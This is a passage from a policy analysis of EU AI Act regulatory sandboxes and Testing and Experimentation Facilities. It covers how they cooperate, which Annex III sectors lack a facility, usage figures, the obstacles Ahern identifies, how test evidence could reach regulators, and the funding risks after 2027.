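A country that adopts such a framework must notify the Commission before using it and remove practical obstacles, including obstacles to using public infrastructure. Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's safeguards, including informed consent. It omits the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output, which might be difficult to meet with a moving vehicle. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that national frameworks for autonomous vehicles were on the agenda for the 18 November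 2026 meeting of the AI Board, which brings together the member states.

### Testing and legal dialogue

Views differ on the main purpose of a sandbox. One view is that it is for legal dialogue, in which a company brings a difficult question and the authority helps answer it. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the examination of "new and complex legal questions" under the authorities' guidance. The recitals of the sandbox regulation likewise say that participation should focus on issues that may raise legal uncertainty. On this view, using a TEF is optional.

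The other view rests on the Act's definition of a sandbox, which covers developing, training, validating and testing a system. Article 58 also requires sandboxes to facilitate the development of tools for measuring accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which an authority would struggle to do if it offered only meetings. The Bundesnetzagentur says that a sandbox can be physical, digital or both, and can include real-world testing.

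The appliedAI Institute's German policy brief *Wie können KI-Reallabore ihr Potenzial in der KI-Verordnung entfalten* presents the sandbox as a strategic tool for learning and calls it a mistake to see it as a "compliance booster". A testing facility could also contribute to that learning. For example, a finding that simultaneous alarms slow operators down would help every city that buys a similar system, provided that the company agrees to publish it.

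The legal text supports dialogue and testing together, and the traffic example shows why they are hard to separate. The authority needed to know how quickly operators reacted to judge whether the operator arrangement was adequate, but the 98% result alone would not have settled the legal question. A company with a technical question and no legal doubt should probably go straight to a TEF, since the authority can reject a project that does not need a sandbox.

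### Cooperation so far

Cooperation between sandboxes and TEFs still seems to be mostly preparatory. CitCom.ai has a portal on sandboxes, and EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that supports the introduction of sandboxes, has worked on ways for sandboxes and TEFs to complement each other. These efforts can help a company or an authority find the right partner, but they are not yet evidence that a facility's results have changed an authority's guidance or shortened a conformity assessment. No national authority appears to have published an exit report on a project carried out at a TEF.

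In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse ran a pilot project to test the conditions for operating a sandbox. The final report by Hesse's digital ministry (Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation, 2026) describes the project as an exercise ahead of the legal duty to set up a sandbox. All three organisers were public bodies, so the pilot is a better guide to how authorities can work together than to how they might use a TEF.

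Authorities and facilities will also need a common way to choose tests. In 2025, researchers in Luxembourg proposed the Sandbox Configurator, an open-source framework for this purpose. Users select tests suited to the system's field from a shared library. The software assembles a test environment and shows the results on a dashboard that both the provider and the authority can use. Developers can add their own open or proprietary tests as modules.

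For the traffic system, such a library might include a test of how well the AI recognises pedestrians in rain or after a camera fails. Measuring the operators' reaction times would still require people and a control room, which a TEF could provide. The researchers proposed the Configurator but did not present it as proven in completed sandbox projects. An authority would also have to decide whether each test in the library measures the legal requirement well, which is difficult while harmonised standards are missing.

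Sandboxes could help fill that gap. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) notes that the Commission must create a single online interface for information about them. Under the draft regulation, authorities had to publish there any benchmarks and testing tools that had proved relevant to compliance, unless publication infringed intellectual property rights. A facility that develops a test method for a sandbox project should therefore agree in advance who owns it and whether others may use it.

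On 4 December 2026, the member states also agreed on a Council recommendation setting out common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

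## Can the facilities do what is expected of them?

Supporters expect the facilities to do much of the technical work of complying with the AI Act. LNE, a French testing laboratory, writes that TEF services prepare small companies for the Act and can also lead to CE marking, a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets EU law. For this to work on a large scale, there must be a facility for the company's product, the company must want to use it, and assessors must take the results into account. The facility must also still be open and affordable when the Act's duties begin to apply.

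The basic argument for the facilities is sound. Few start-ups could build a simulated control room or persuade several hospitals to share X-rays. According to CoordinaTEF, small companies have to show that their AI works, complies with EU rules and is useful under real conditions, and the facilities spare them the cost of building their own infrastructure. *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, adds that regulatory guidance is also often scarce and expensive.

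At least one product has gained market approval after such help. Slides from a July 2026 webinar by the European Commission (2026) describe Cardio.AI, software that analyses heart recordings. A notified body had raised questions about the product, and auditors had found faults in the company's quality management system. Through TEF-Health, the Portuguese institute IPN updated the technical documentation, helped resolve the audit findings and advised on medical-device law. The software then received CE marking as a medical device.

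The approval was under medical-device law, not the AI Act, and the software was already in clinical use, so the company might have succeeded without TEF-Health. IPN mostly provided advice and help with paperwork. For some companies, a facility's experience with files and audits may be more useful than its test equipment.

### Sectors with and without a facility

The Commission had chosen the four sectors by 2022, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and they overlap only partly with the eight areas of Annex III. The table compares these areas with the fields the Commission lists for each network.

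| Annex III area | Closest facility | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Biometrics** | CitCom.ai, for cameras in public places | Partial |
| **Critical infrastructure** | CitCom.ai, for traffic and energy | Good |
| **Education and vocational training** | None | None |
| **Employment and management of workers** | None, although AI-MATTERS might test software that assigns tasks in a factory | Very limited |
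| **Essential private and public services** | TEF-Health for emergency triage of patients, CitCom.ai for some city services | Partial, with nothing for credit scoring |
| **Law enforcement** | None | None |
| **Migration, asylum and border control** | None | None |
| **Justice and democratic processes** | None | None |

Five of the eight areas therefore have no facility of their own. The planned energy facility would not change this, because it would serve an area that CitCom.ai already covers. The facilities match Annex I better, since TEF-Health covers medical devices, and AI-MATTERS and agrifoodTEF cover many machines. But Annex I also includes toys and lifts, which have no dedicated network.

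Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports that the Spanish authorities chose 12 projects from 44 applications for their pilot sandbox. Two concerned critical infrastructure and four concerned machinery or health products, so about half had an obvious facility to use. The others included two recruitment or job-matching systems, a credit-scoring tool and an age-checking system. The authorities deliberately chose a varied group, so these proportions do not measure demand across the market.

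A company with recruitment software might not need a test site, because it can measure error rates on stored job applications in its own office. It would still need realistic applications from people of different ages, sexes and origins, and preferably an outsider to run the test. A TEF that checks data sets could help with part of this, although recital 145 limits its support to its field of competence.

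The gap is more serious because most Annex III providers assess their own compliance. The recruitment company has neither a TEF in its field nor a notified body to examine its work, and its duties begin eight months before those of medical-device makers. It will have to hire a private laboratory or rely on its own tests.

### Use so far

In an early analysis of 26 experiments at CitCom.ai, researchers divided the network's services into seven categories and linked them to three established concepts: testbeds, which are technical test environments; living labs, where users try a product in everyday surroundings; and regulatory sandboxes. Testbed services were clearly the most used, followed by three living-lab categories. The category linked to sandboxes was the least used, which the researchers attributed to sandboxes still being in development.

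A sample of 26 experiments is too small to give precise shares. If five had used a particular service, the share would be 19%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 34%. That interval also assumes a random sample, but all 26 experiments came from one network. The analysis still suggests that CitCom.ai's early customers came mainly for technical tests. It is weak evidence about future demand for sandbox support, because hardly any country had opened a sandbox at the time, so few customers could have wanted help with one.

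CitCom.ai has since run more than 180 experiments, at 15 sites with 29 testing zones. *AI for Smart cities* (Lhoas, 2024) gives its budget as EUR 40 million, which works out at roughly EUR 220,000 per experiment. This overstates the cost of a single test, because the budget also pays for building the sites and the network still has a year to run, but it does show that the facilities are expensive to maintain if few companies use them.

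The other networks' figures mostly describe what they offer. TEF-Health lists more than 360 services. According to an undated European Commission summary, agrifoodTEF has a catalogue of more than 200 services, and its partners were already delivering over 50 of them. agrifoodTEF ultimately aims to help more than 5,000 innovators, at least three-quarters of them SMEs. To reach that number within its five-year grant, it would have to help an average of four new innovators every working day.

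FBK, an Italian research foundation, coordinates agrifoodTEF and is a partner in AI-MATTERS and TEF-Health. Its *X-TEF* (2025) mentions the first AI-MATTERS services, in process optimisation, data management and predictive analysis.

None of these figures shows how many customers had a high-risk system or used a test report in a conformity assessment. A farm robot that sprays more accurately after a test is a success for agrifoodTEF, but it may have little to do with the AI Act. To judge how much the facilities contribute to compliance, an evaluator would need to follow customers after the test and record whether an assessor accepted the results.

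### Whether the official route is worth the effort

A company that has found a suitable facility must still decide whether to test there privately or as part of a sandbox. Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, sees three obstacles to successful sandboxes: the authorities' capacity, coordination between countries and their appeal to providers.

Authorities need staff who understand AI, product safety and fundamental rights. Financial technology sandboxes, the model for those in the AI Act, have taken a lot of staff time. Coordination is difficult because two authorities may interpret the same requirement differently, which would allow providers to choose the more lenient authority. An authority's guidance might also conflict with a harmonised standard published later.

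The third obstacle is that a provider gives up a lot for an uncertain benefit. It may have to disclose algorithms and trade secrets to an authority that also deals with its competitors. The authority must inform the AI Office if it stops a test because of a serious risk. Completing the sandbox does not give the provider a presumption of conformity, which it could get by applying a harmonised standard once one exists. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence that large companies with good lawyers and testing teams may therefore skip the sandbox.

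The law does, however, require sandbox results to be taken positively into account, which Ahern acknowledges could be valuable if it speeds up conformity assessment. The size of the benefit is uncertain because notified bodies have little experience with such results so far. Luxembourg's planned sandbox would offer an "assurance of compliance" and leave the "stamp" to notified bodies.

Some scholars want the EU to go further and grant a presumption of conformity to systems that complete a sandbox project. This would avoid duplicate work, but it could give buyers a false impression of safety. It would probably also worsen the capacity problem, since an authority would have to examine each system almost as thoroughly as a notified body does.

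Ahern's argument implies that an authority short of engineers has a good reason to use a TEF's staff and equipment. It also implies that a company worried about confidentiality may prefer to book the TEF directly and forgo the sandbox's legal benefits. Spain has tried to reassure sandbox participants by requiring that their business secrets be kept confidential permanently. An authority that involves a TEF could require the same of the facility in the sandbox plan.

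Ahern also suggests that companies run early experiments at facilities such as TEFs and use sandboxes for products closer to sale. She cites OECD advice that sandboxes are most useful at technology readiness levels 7 to 9. Since TEFs take products at levels 6 to 8, a company could test a prototype at a facility first, then take the remaining legal questions to a sandbox. Ahern recommends an EU audit of all available support, because small companies struggle to tell the schemes apart.

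National resources are another source of uncertainty. In its 2026 briefing, the European Parliamentary Research Service warns that some authorities may receive more money and staff than others, so companies could get more support in some countries than in others. It also notes that authorities had to design their sandboxes and recruit staff before the Commission adopted detailed rules.

The briefing repeats Ahern's count from mid-2025, when only Spain had a working sandbox. Five countries were preparing one, four had announced that they intended to set one up, and 16 had published no detailed plans. Ahern's list omits Greece. The EU has since given countries another year and adopted the detailed rules, which eases the time pressure but does not provide staff.

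TEFs could reduce some of these differences because they must serve companies from every member state on equal terms. An authority in a country without a suitable hospital or test street could supervise a test at a facility abroad. It would still need its own lawyers and supervisors, and a trial on public roads would also involve the host country's authorities.

### What regulators could learn from the tests

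Besides helping individual companies, tests could show regulators which requirements are hard to meet and which measurements are useful. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might work. The title refers to a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman, in which society influences individuals and their combined actions influence society in turn.

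In the AI Act's version, the Commission is at the top and the companies that develop or use AI are at the bottom. Between them are the competent authorities, notified bodies, standards organisations and the AI Office. Legal requirements become more specific at each level down, until a company turns them into tests of its own system. The test results then go back up and can lead to better guidance, standards or laws.

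Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that this evidence should come from "technical sandboxes", their term for environments that measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias, with or without an authority's involvement. They do not discuss TEFs, but many TEF test set-ups would fit the definition. They identify three settings for such tests, and each poses a different difficulty for a facility.

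| Setting | How evidence could reach regulators | Difficulty for a TEF |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-assessment** | The provider shares its experience through the Act's Advisory Forum or a standards committee | Sharing is voluntary, and the report normally stays in the provider's files |
| **Regulatory sandbox** | The authority collects results and shares them with the AI Board and the AI Office | The facility needs an authority that involves it |
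| **Notified body** | The body reviews the provider's evidence and reports to the authorities | The body may see only the tests that the provider submits |

Annex VII lets the notified body demand further tests or run its own, so the researchers' description of its work as a review of the quality management system and documentation is too narrow. The third setting could therefore involve producing new evidence as well as passing on existing results.

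To make results comparable, the researchers propose a common machine-readable format, a shared data structure, standard descriptions of test tools and a dictionary of metrics. Without the dictionary, one hospital in the invented X-ray test might count very small lung collapses while another left them out, so their detection rates would measure different things. A standards committee that combined the two rates could misjudge what accuracy is achievable.

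The paper presents a theoretical model, using evidence from the AI Act and earlier research. It makes a good case that the law contains channels through which test results could reach regulators. It does not show that results already reach regulators this way, or that regulators would act on them. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues leave building the components and measuring their effect to future work.

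The researchers also discuss why the model might fail. Companies may fear that shared results will incriminate them, so the researchers suggest using early findings for learning rather than as grounds for penalties. This would matter most to companies that test privately at a TEF, without a regulatory sandbox's protection from fines. Fairness and other fundamental rights are also hard to express as metrics, and large companies may have more influence than small ones over the standards that result.

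Three of the five researchers work at the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, which takes part in CitCom.ai and says it contributes expertise in assessing AI. The institute could benefit if such testing became more common, which is a reason to look for confirmation from regulators who have used the results.

### Funding after 2027

The CitCom.ai project runs from January 2023 to December 2027, according to Lhoas. The agrifoodTEF project also began in January 2023 and is due to last five years. If neither project is extended, both will end about four weeks after the duties for Annex III systems begin and seven months before those for Annex I products.

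The overlap with the sandboxes will also be short. A company that applies to a sandbox opened at the August 2027 deadline might have less than two months to complete a project with CitCom.ai before the grant ends. The traffic-light company from the earlier example would struggle to fit two rounds of tests and a street trial into that time.

In its slides for the July 2026 webinar, TEF-Health says that it will "continue past 2027" but does not name a source of funding. According to FBK, participants in one session at a 2025 meeting of the four networks concluded that the networks' financial survival would require coordination between European and national funds. The EU's current seven-year budget, which pays for the Digital Europe Programme, also ends in 2027, so further EU support will depend on the next budget or on an extension of the existing projects.

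Customer fees could replace part of the grants. But Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* calls the current discounts crucial because they reduce the financial risk of validation and compliance work for smaller companies. TEF-Health already asks customers to choose between a subsidised service and a "fast track", which presumably costs more. Demand at a subsidised price does not show how many companies would pay full price, and the small companies that most need a facility are the least able to afford it.

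The legal duties may also bring the facilities new paying customers. A manufacturer that needs evidence for a notified body in 2028 has a stronger reason to buy a test than one that was curious in 2024. Harmonised standards could add to this demand if they specify tests that few companies can run themselves. But a facility that depends on these fees may concentrate on profitable tests and larger customers, and public funding would still be needed to keep prices low for start-ups.

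A company may also need a facility more than once. If the X-ray start-up tests its software in 2027 and changes the design in 2029, it may want to repeat the test on the same images to see whether performance has fallen. Before booking, it should ask whether the hospital will keep the images and the test method after the grant ends, and what a second test would cost.
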